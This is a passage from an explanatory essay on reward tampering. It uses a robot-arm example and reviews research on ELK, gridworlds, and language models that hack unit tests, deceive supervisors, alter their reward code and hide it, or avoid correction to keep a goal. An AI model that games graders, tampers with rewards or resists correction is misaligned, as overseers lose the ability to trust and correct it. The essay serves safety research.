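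The selection model has limits that matter most for very capable AIs. It assumes the AI has some chance of trying the relevant behaviour, but many current models finish training without trying tricks that would have earned more reward. It also leaves out most of how AIs reflect on and revise their goals. The model's author added in 2026 that this reflection might turn out to be the main influence on what AIs pursue.

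### The truth, or what an observer would conclude

A robot arm could have a goal about appearances that isn't tied to particular pixels, such as making the bin look full to a careful observer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a version of this problem in an AI that answers questions.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what would follow from a series of actions and predicts what the camera would show. Its reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

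The reporter could learn to do this in at least two ways. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" uses the actions and video alone to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

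Learnable mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorems, and true-state reward removes those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues accept that correct labels would favour the direct translator if they covered cases where an observer would be fooled, but doubt that any practical set of labels would be enough.

In one of their examples, a person could think of 100 ways to hack the vault's camera. An operator uses hack 9 and labels the resulting video truthfully. An observer who thinks only of hacks 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 hacks, gets every case right. It would still miss a hack that no person could have thought of.

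Something similar could happen to the arm. If the simulator contains photographs of full bins, true-state reward penalizes the goal of making the image look like a full bin. But if every photograph in training shows a glossy surface or a paper edge, true-state reward doesn't penalize the goal of making the image look like a full bin with neither of these signs.

A network might learn to predict an observer's beliefs instead of reporting the facts it already represents, because prediction could become the simpler option as its model of the world grows. A human simulator, which predicts those beliefs, has to contain a model of human reasoning, but the size of that model doesn't depend on how the AI represents the world. The size of a translator, which reports the facts, does. If the AI represents the world as objects, the translator can look up where the diamond is, but if it represents the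 world as atoms or fields, the translator needs a long series of definitions to get from those to a diamond.

In the block example, the computation needed to check whether the block is in the bin depends on how the arm's model represents the block's position. If the model stores the position as three coordinates, the check takes a few comparisons. If it instead divides the workspace into 100 × 100 × 100 cells and stores what is in each one, a bin that takes up 1% of the space covers 10,000 cells, while a 64-by-64-pixel camera image has only 4,096 pixels. Counting inputs is a crude measure, since recognizing a block in pixels takes more work than looking up a cell. But it shows that a model can have the information in a form that still takes a lot of computation to use.

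To favor the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing slow reporters, which they found more promising than penalizing complicated ones. The direct translator can save time by reusing what the predictor has already worked out about what is happening, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a person's beliefs. The penalty works only if the training questions are hard enough for this reuse to save a lot of time.

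In some cases, though, an AI can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show a safe diamond forever, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will think the diamond is safe, but it would need more computation to work out whether the theft goes ahead. Similarly, once a picture covers the arm's camera, the arm can predict the next image without working out where the block will end up.

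Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore show that correct labels don't guarantee a direct translator, but not that training usually produces a human simulator. A human simulator is also less likely with true-state reward than in the vault, because no person's judgment affects the reward. The more realistic danger for the arm is an ordinary image classifier that learned to recognize full bins. Michaud and colleagues' Seaquest reward model took this kind of shortcut by relying on the score display.

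### Attempts to favour the direct translator

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for ways to make training produce the direct translator. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC gave prizes to proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had listed by then, but it later found new counterexamples to the main winning approaches.

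One winning idea was to penalize a reporter for sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a safe diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. Eventually the screen goes up between two camera frames and leaves no trace on the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer before and after this point, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on such jumps would favour the direct translator if similar situations always had similar representations inside the AI. ARC objected that they might not, because if the AI stores facts as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes the situation it describes.

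Another winning idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than a person's mistaken beliefs. But the reporter could hide a code in its answers. People watching the video can't check answers about places the camera doesn't show, so the reporter could use those answers to pass information to the second AI while still misreporting what matters.

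ARC later tried to identify real objects by their role in causing observations. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the approach with a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Two sensors, A and B, each fire in 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A in 0.0001% of time steps. This actually happens in 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times as often, because gliders travel from A to B.

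Now suppose B fires 100 steps after A for some other reason. Gliders still explain nearly all of the correlation in the training data, but not this case, so the method flags it. Applied to the arm, the method would look for the usual reason the camera shows a full bin, which is that light from a block in the bin reaches the lens. A photograph produces the same image for a different reason, so the method would flag it even if nobody had ever labelled a photograph as a fake.

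It is hard to flag fakes without also flagging real objects that have an unusual history. In training, gliders form by chance, so the method might reject a genuine glider that came from a machine built to produce them. ARC hopes to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of both sensors' readings, which would be the glider rather than whatever produced it, but isn't sure this will work. Without such a fix, a method that learned from the arm's training might reject a real block because a person dropped it into the bin.

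## What happens when reward starts to arrive through sensors?

Suppose we move the block arm from the simulator to a real workbench, where a classifier computes the reward from the overhead camera's image and a picture of a full bin lies within the arm's reach. If the arm's weights are frozen, whether it tampers by showing the picture to the camera depends only on what it learned in the simulator. If it keeps learning, it gets rewarded for tampering, whatever goal it learned in the simulator.

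### A frozen arm

Nothing the classifier reports can change a frozen arm, so the four candidates act as the simulator left them.

A world-directed arm has no reason to put the picture under the camera, though it may knock it there by accident. An observation-directed arm does so once it can predict how the picture would change the camera's image. An arm that never saw a picture in training may be unable to predict this and may treat the picture as an irrelevant object.

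An arm that has learned only habits could tamper without having any goal. If it has learned to grasp anything block-colored and drop it over a dark rectangle, it may grasp the picture, which shows a block, and drop it over the bin, so that the camera shows a full bin.

The reward-directed arm acts on its belief about where reward comes from, and moving it to the workbench can change that belief. If the arm has a memory and notices unfamiliar lighting or camera noise, it may conclude that a classifier now sets the reward and start trying to control the camera image.

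Let p be the probability that the arm uses the picture when it can. A frozen arm with p = 0.0001 does so about once in 10,000 opportunities, and a successful fake doesn't make the next one more likely.

### An arm that keeps learning

Now the arm learns from the classifier. As in the earlier example, p is a logistic function of one adjustable number θ. The picture always fools the classifier, so faking gets a reward of 1. Doing the task succeeds 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8. Faking therefore has an advantage of D = 0.2, and the expected reward is 0.8 + Dp.

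The gradient of this reward with respect to θ is Dp(1 − p). Measure time t as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If each update follows the expected gradient, then

dθ/dt = Dp(1 − p),

and since a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much,

dp/dt = Dp²(1 − p)².

When p is small, it appears twice in this rate. The arm rarely tries the picture, and a given change in θ barely moves a probability that is already close to zero. Integrating from a starting value p₀ gives the time until the arm uses the picture in half of its opportunities:

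T = (1/D) [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)].

The table takes a learning rate of 1 and one opportunity per update. The last column comes from adding up p along the way.

| Starting probability p₀ | Updates until p = 0.5 | Times the arm uses the picture on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 541 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 5,064 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 50,087 | 51 |

The arm's original goal affects only p₀, the starting probability of tampering. An observation-directed arm that understands the picture starts near 1 and has little left to learn. A world-directed arm may start at 0.0001 and take 50,000 updates to reach one half, but the gradient still pushes it toward tampering. Training in the simulator can therefore delay tampering, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

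Most of the delay comes from how rarely the arm uses the picture at first. Cutting p₀ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the process about 93 times as long, but less than doubles the number of successful fakes needed. Starting from 0.0001, the arm uses the picture less than once in 100 opportunities for about 99% of the 50,087 updates. After 40,000 updates, p is still only about 0.0005, so a test with 100 opportunities would probably not detect the faking.

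If the simulator contained usable pictures, the same formula shows how long true-state reward took to suppress faking. In the simulator, honest work earned 0.8 and faking earned 0, so the 0.8 advantage favored honest work. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.0001 took about 12,500 updates, and sensor reward takes four times as many to reverse this. If the simulator had no pictures, training there did not suppress faking, and p₀ depends on the arm's other training.

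The incentive to fake success shrinks as the arm gets better at the task. If the arm succeeds without faking 98% of the time, as the real robots of Sun and colleagues did on average, D falls to 0.02 and every delay in the table becomes ten times as long. A perfect arm gains nothing by faking unless faking is quicker. With γ = 0.99, doing the task in 14 steps earns 0.869 and faking it in 5 steps earns 0.951, so faking would again have an advantage of about 0.08. Delays also grow when opportunities to fake are rare, and are ten times as long if a picture is within reach in only one episode out of ten.

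Exploration bonuses have the opposite effect. Many algorithms reward randomness by adding τ times the entropy of the policy's choices, which adds τ ln((1 − p)/p) to D in the gradient. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* uses τ = 0.05. At p = 0.0001, this adds 0.46 to D and more than triples the push towards the picture.

Real training is noisier than this, and ordinary episodes can also raise or lower p because the network's weights are shared. The numbers illustrate how the delay depends on p₀ and D, and are not forecasts for a real arm.

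### How tampering enters the causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyze the same incentive with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximizes, circles are everything else, and arrows show causal influence. Causing an event is an "instrumental goal" if the agent can do so and the event increases its observed reward. Both conditions can hold only if the event lies on a path that follows the arrows from a decision to a reward.

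In a causal graph like those in the behavioral selection model, one path from the arm's action to its reward runs through the block's position. A second path is sensor tampering, which bypasses the block and changes how the image relates to the scene. Tampering can't increase the reward unless this second path exists, and even with that path, it may not. For example, tampering would gain nothing if the classifier already gave every image the maximum score.

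The image also affects reward by informing the arm's next action. If the arm and the classifier share one camera, an arm that covers it can't see the next block, which gives the arm some reason to keep the view clear. A separate camera for the classifier removes this reason, so designers who add one to get a better view of the bin may make tampering more attractive.

The diagrams show what would raise an agent's reward but not which goal a trained network has, a question Everitt and colleagues don't address. Their two remedies for sensor tampering change what the reward depends on, so that tampering no longer raises it.

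### Rewarding histories or beliefs

The first remedy computes reward from the whole history of observations and actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one such reward avoids the problem if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. Their proof uses a reward that the agent receives only for as long as it has done exactly what that policy would do. In their small gridworld, this means rewarding an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops.

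Everitt and colleagues point out that such a reward has little practical use, because anyone who could write it down could program the policy directly. A useful reward has to be given for success however the agent achieves it. For the block arm, the reward might come from a classifier that grades the whole video, provided the classifier has learned from its training data what fetching a picture looks like.

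The second remedy, based on Hibbard's proposal, computes reward from the agent's beliefs. A model-based agent summarizes its history in a belief state B, which it uses to predict what it will observe next. The reward function scores B instead of the image. An arm that watched itself slide the picture into place should still believe that the block is on the table, so it would receive no reward.

This works only if the reward function can read the beliefs correctly. Suppose the belief state (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that the bin is full. After more training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed.

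An agent that foresees such a change may have a reason to avoid updating its predictive model, even when the update would make the model more accurate. But Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to influence its predictive model if it plans as though the current one will stay in use. The result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

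The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the block only if the block's position will affect some future observation. In the gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view, so the real diamonds still matter for prediction. If a picture permanently covers the arm's camera and the arm has no other sensor, the block's position no longer affects anything the model has to predict. The model may then lose track of the block, and the reward function would lack the information it needs.

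### Could the arm protect its own goal?

Unlike the one-number policy, a capable agent might understand what training does to it, and Turner argues that it would then try to keep its goal. He imagines an AI that comes to care mainly about bananas early in training. If it still does midway through, it has a reason to steer the rest of its training so that it keeps making bananas, since an AI with other goals would make fewer. He considers this argument reasonably strong but not airtight.

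A world-directed arm that reasoned this way would not use the picture, because using it once would make the arm more likely to use it again, and eventually fewer blocks would end up in bins. In the formula, such an arm has p₀ = 0 and T is infinite.

This requires the arm to have learned that it is still in training, that the picture would earn reward, and that reward would change its later behavior. Nothing in the block arm's training teaches it any of this. Its goal also has to extend past the current episode. If its only goal is to get this block into this bin, an update that changes what it does tomorrow doesn't interfere with that goal.

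The arm would also need control over what it experiences. Learning algorithms often add random variation to an agent's actions, and if that alone makes the arm use the picture once in 10,000 opportunities, training can reinforce the behavior. Even an arm that never uses the picture learns from the classifier's other mistakes. If the classifier accepts a block balanced on the rim of the bin, the arm will learn to leave blocks there from genuine attempts that end that way.

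Finally, the argument covers only how a world-directed goal might last once an agent has it. It gives no reason to expect such a goal to form, since an agent with a goal about images could protect that goal in the same way.

Everitt and colleagues give an example of this last problem. They consider an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function and foresees that a different reward function would change its later actions. They show that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. This holds if the reward function scores only states of the world, doesn't directly affect the world and carries no information about how the world will change.

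In their gridworld, the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favors rocks over diamonds. Visiting the user would correct it, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. A version that plans as though its reward function will never change doesn't avoid the user or tamper with its reward settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. So an agent that could foresee changes to its goal and protect a good goal from sensor reward would also protect a bad goal from correction.

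### Agents that learned from corruptible feedback

*REALab* gave researchers a way to observe tampering in a 3D simulator. Ordinary simulators send reward to the agent through a channel it can't alter. REALab stores the reward in the simulated world, as the distance between two blocks along one axis. Moving one block corrupts the reward reading temporarily, and moving the other corrupts it permanently. The agent learned from this reading, and the researchers used the true score only for evaluation.

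In one task, agents were supposed to collect apples. An agent that learned from reward stored in blocks went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. A second agent learned from advice about the value of each action and maximized this advice one step at a time. It collected apples until it happened to stand next to a block that stored the advice, and then it picked up the block. A third agent imitated demonstrations stored in the same way, and the researchers didn't see it tamper with the blocks.

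*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), a companion paper, describes a remedy in which the agent asks for feedback on a separately sampled action rather than the one it takes. If the agent corrupts the reading by picking up a block, that reading counts towards the sampled action, so training does not systematically reinforce picking up the block.

The second REALab agent shows that short-sighted agents tamper when one step is enough, but when tampering takes several steps, shortening the agent's horizon can prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld where blocking a camera lets an agent score twice. The reward for each box was accurate, but the episode ended only when the camera saw a box go into the hole.

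Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera, but agents that optimized only their immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each step did not. In the released data that *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* analyzed, the approval-trained agents behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. In short pilot runs, agents trained with a learned overseer instead of a perfect one also didn't cheat, but the best of them did the job only 11.9% of the time.

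### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known test of sensor tampering. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden score counts those that really are. One cell contains a bucket that covers the agent's head while it stands there, making every tomato look watered.

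Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the observed reward for a million steps. The agents earned high observed reward and did poorly on the hidden score. They were trained to do this, so the result is not evidence about how an agent generalizes from accurate reward. Leike and colleagues ask how such an agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once.

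In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted these gridworlds to text and tested four language models on them. The table gives the models' average scores on tomato watering, a task they had not been trained on.

| Model | Hidden score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
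| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observations. However, the prompts gave the models only the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, with no mention of tomatoes, a task or a reward, to keep them from recognizing a familiar test. A model that stepped on the bucket while exploring would show the same gap as one trying to look successful. Qwen3-235B-Instruct probably has equal scores because it never stepped on the bucket, and it may just not have gone that way.

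Another gridworld in the study shows that such scores can be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on a test of whether an agent resists interruption, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four gridworlds that did not include tomato watering. In two of the four, the observed reward differed from the hidden score, and the models trained on the observed reward.

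In one of these, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always subtracts the penalty. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so training produced the gap.

Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models settled on the shortcut before they found the safe path. But that can't be the whole explanation. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward, so even a model that explored everything would have a reason to take it.

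The other is a boat race, in which the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over one tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without any training on the task, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The two strategies earn nearly the same observed reward, so which one a model learns depends mostly on what it tries first.

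Accurate reward didn't guarantee success either. In a third gridworld, where the observed reward matched the hidden score, most of the models learned to walk into water, which ended the episode early and so avoided the penalty for each further step. One run of the largest model found the goal instead.

### Accurate reward first, tampering later

All of these reinforcement-learning agents could exploit the flaw from the start of their training on the task. The case closest to the block arm's is an experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026). Its agents first trained in versions of four gridworlds, including tomato watering, that had no way to cheat. Without the bucket, tomatoes look watered exactly when they are watered, so the observed reward equals the true-state reward, and training on either would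 produce the same network.

They then made cheating possible and compared several ways of continuing training. Agents that kept learning from the observed reward in the ordinary way learned to cheat, while those switched to the true reward did not. As with the one-number policy, accurate early training did not stop agents from learning to cheat when they were later trained on sensor reward.

Whether an agent learns to pursue a reward can depend a lot on luck. Opryshko and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot arm for reaching a target that moved between episodes, and gave it a one-time bonus of 50 if it held its tip in a certain small region for 15 steps. Random movements almost never triggered the bonus. The arm typically discovered it when the target happened to fall inside the region, so that reaching the target also put the tip there. After that, it consistently learned to go for the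 bonus.

Freezing the agents would have avoided this, but in the simulated arm and two simulated walking robots, frozen policies did substantially worse than those that kept learning from the true reward. The frozen policies had learned only from random movements, so a well-trained arm would lose less by being frozen.

Opryshko and colleagues also built a practical version of goal protection. Their method keeps a model of the reward the agent has learned to expect. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both copies by the agent's current values and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Agents with this filter never received the true reward, but they performed about as well as agents trained on it.

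The designers added the filter, and the ordinary agents showed no sign of protecting their goals without it. The filter also had to look far enough ahead. A version that compared the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent cheating, because by the time the agent's behavior changed, its learned values had already changed to favor the new behavior. An agent that checked its own goal one update at a time could drift in the same way.

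In tomato watering, the filter worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that kept track of the real tomatoes while the bucket was on the agent's head. In another comparison, they froze the reward model after the first stage and kept training the agent on its predictions, without a filter. This matched training on the true reward in five of seven tasks. In tomato watering, however, observed reward rose far above what actually watering the tomatoes could earn, while the true score fell. The reward model had been trained only on accurate rewards, but it had evidently learned to predict high reward whenever the tomatoes looked watered, as they did when the agent wore the bucket.

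## What do language models trained on accurate rewards show?

Language models provide evidence that robots so far do not. They first learn to predict text in a huge collection, and developers then often train them further with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score. For example, the program can compare a math answer with an answer key, or score code with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check its outputs.

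Rewarding answers that match a correct answer key comes closest to true-state reward, because a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing it looks. Sound unit tests come close, but they check only some inputs and often run on the same computer as the model's code. If that code can interfere with the tests, the reward is more like one based on the camera over the bin than one based on the block's coordinates.

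The analogy is weaker in two places. Unlike a small network trained only on a simulated table, a language model has usually read about reinforcement learning, graders and test suites, so it can suspect that a grader exists even when nobody mentions one. A language model also doesn't see its answer through a camera, so the closest thing to a goal about images is a goal of making the answer look right to whatever checks it, which is hard to tell apart from a goal of getting reward. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a model tries to do the task or to satisfy the grader than about whether it cares about objects or their images.

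### Training without a loophole, testing with one

The benchmark *Steering RL Training* is the closest match to the missing robot experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems in two versions of an environment. In one version, the model could replace the test procedure with its own and earn full reward for a program that didn't work. In the other, the model couldn't replace the test procedure, so only working programs earned full reward. The researchers ran the training three times in each version, with different random seeds. After 200 training steps, they gave the models from both versions new problems where the test procedure could be replaced.

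| Training | Answers that exploited the loophole in testing |
|---|---|
| None | About 0% |
| No loophole | About 0% |
| Loophole open | 79% |
| Loophole open, hacks penalized | About 0% |
| Loophole open, hacks discarded | 0.9% |

The second row shows that models trained without a loophole practically never used one when it later became available. All the models started from the same pretrained network, so the gap between 0% and 79% comes from the training environment.

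However, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before any reinforcement learning, so accurate reward had very little cheating to train away. The model was also answering without step-by-step reasoning, and the training prompts without a loophole never mentioned a test procedure. The result shows that accurate reward for programming did not create a habit of cheating, but it doesn't show that the model would have declined to use the loophole if it had understood it.

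The result may also depend on the loophole. The researchers tried two other loopholes, in which the prompt showed some of the tests and the model could change them. Both the untrained model and the one trained without a loophole sometimes exploited these, but the researchers ran each variation only once.

The setup in the penalty row is closer to true-state reward in a simulator that contains usable pictures. The researchers checked each program against the real tests and subtracted as much reward for a hack as a correct program earned. A hack therefore earned no more than an ordinary wrong answer, and the models didn't learn to hack. When the researchers made this check wrong 10% of the time, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate rose to 15%.

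Discarding the hacks worked slightly less well because some answers contained a working program and also replaced the test procedure. These answers passed the real tests and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the replacement along with the program. Similarly, if the arm puts the block in the bin and then slides a picture under the camera, the coordinate check returns 1 and the update makes both actions more likely. True-state reward has an advantage over discarding, however, because it also scores fakes that come without a real success, and those scores discourage using the picture.

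### Honest answers from a model told to cheat

Training only on correct outcomes can even increase cheating, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). (TurnTrout is the username of Alex Turner, who argued that reward is not what trained agents aim for.) Their method had four steps:

1. Give the model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A program can pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which counts as a hack.
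2. Instruct the model to pass the tests even if it has to use special cases. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
3. Sample ten answers to each problem and keep only honest ones. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked the results by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. Delete the instruction from the prompts and train the model to reproduce the examples, including the reasoning that it wrote before each program.

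The retrained model hacked significantly more often than the baseline on new problems of the same kind. Hacking fell when the researchers trained on honest answers without changing the prompts.

Their explanation is that the examples taught the model to think about passing tests. In the final dataset, the model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of the tests was wrong in 20%. All the programs were honest, but the model had written the reasoning after being told to cheat.

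A made-up example shows how such reasoning could outweigh honest answers. Suppose that with a neutral prompt, the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers. It hacks in 40% of those and in 2% of the rest, or about 6% overall. The instruction raises the share of answers with such thoughts to 60%, and the overall hacking rate to 25%. Once the hacks are removed, 48% of the remaining answers contain such thoughts. If the model learns to think this way 48% of the time and still hacks at the same rates with and without such thoughts, it will hack in 20% of its answers. The honest endings reduce hacking, but they would have to cut the rate after such thoughts from 40% to 10% to bring the overall rate back to 6%.

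This also suggests why the effect varied between models. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with. A model that already reasons about the tests most of the time has less of that habit to learn from the examples, so their honest endings may affect it more. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

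Some readers of the study objected that the examples might all look suspicious, which would make the result unsurprising. The researchers posted ten at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. Another objection was that filtering might favour odd cases. On problems that are hard to hack, a model can talk about hacking and still write an honest program, so those answers pass the filter. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it. Nobody has reported what happens when a model trains on the programs without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

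The researchers also compared their result with ordinary training on examples that were all hacks, and found nearly as much hacking. That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, so the model could learn to hack when told to and otherwise behave normally.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports roughly the reverse experiment. During reinforcement learning, the researchers used prompts that told two Qwen models about a loophole, and both exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the test prompts left out this information, the hacking almost disappeared. The same technique was less reliable in *Steering RL Training*, where some models learned to hack almost every time and kept doing so without the prompt. Still, depending on how its prompts change, a model rewarded for cheating can later behave honestly, and a model trained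 on honest answers can later cheat.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* has limited relevance to the block arm. It trained a model to imitate selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and an instruction to cheat had shaped those answers. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack. Turner sees the result as support for his view that training reinforces the thinking that led to a rewarded action, but here that thinking was part of the text the model learned to reproduce. The arm writes nothing down, and Turner has acknowledged that an update need not strengthen the computations that led to a rewarded action.

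### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model that never cheats may still be doing only what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking in this sense is close to a reward-directed goal, but the definition doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

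The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. Stating the claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no example to copy.

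One belief is not enough to identify reward-seeking. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like it as well. The researchers therefore gave each model two beliefs that conflict. In one copy, the grader G prefers style f and another party D, such as the users, prefers the alternative, ¬f. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of answers that use style f, the gap is

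R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To compare styles that start out common with styles that start out rare, the researchers also measure the gap in log-odds, replacing each R with ln(R / (1 − R)).

To check the measure, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect its training was too weak, since the original model already favoured the grader.

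A second check used models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the training had produced weaker hacking in Kimi.

### A trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the measure to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They compared three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which required retraining 36 copies of each snapshot.

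Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the first and last snapshots, whichever other party it was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later snapshots had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too, so that explanation is unlikely. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short programming tasks and much less certain on some longer ones.

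Another experiment tested whether the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

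| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

When the early snapshot believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. Before reading any of the documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, produced a similar pattern.

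These results show a growing dependence on beliefs about the grader, but they don't show that accurate reward caused it, because the paper doesn't establish that every reward in the run was accurate. If some graders accepted bad work, o3 would have had a reason to attend to the grader at the expense of the task. Redwood's models certainly trained on flawed rewards, since they earned reward by altering the tests. Comparing them with models trained on the same problems with tamper-proof tests would show how much of the increase came from the flawed rewards.

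There is also only one o3 run, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A model that follows the grader's preferred coding style is not tampering with anything. The promise-breaking result is more worrying, because the late snapshot knowingly deceived a supervisor in some of its written reasoning.

Accurate reward would not necessarily prevent the problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter summary, notes that a model trained with a perfect grader could still misgeneralize once grading is absent or no longer influences it. As with the block arm, accurate reward would not favour a model that does the task honestly over a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly.

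Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that found signs of grader awareness in one of its newer models, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected these signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model has to be aware of a grader to want its approval, but awareness alone doesn't show that the model wants approval.

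### The 2024 tampering study

An earlier paper, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether small kinds of cheating lead to larger ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering a user's political views to marking unfinished work as complete. They then gave it access to what looked like the code that computed its reward, a situation they never trained it in.

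The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and hid the change in 7 of those 45. A model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate was probably below 0.003%. When the researchers trained away the flattery, tampering became much rarer but didn't stop.

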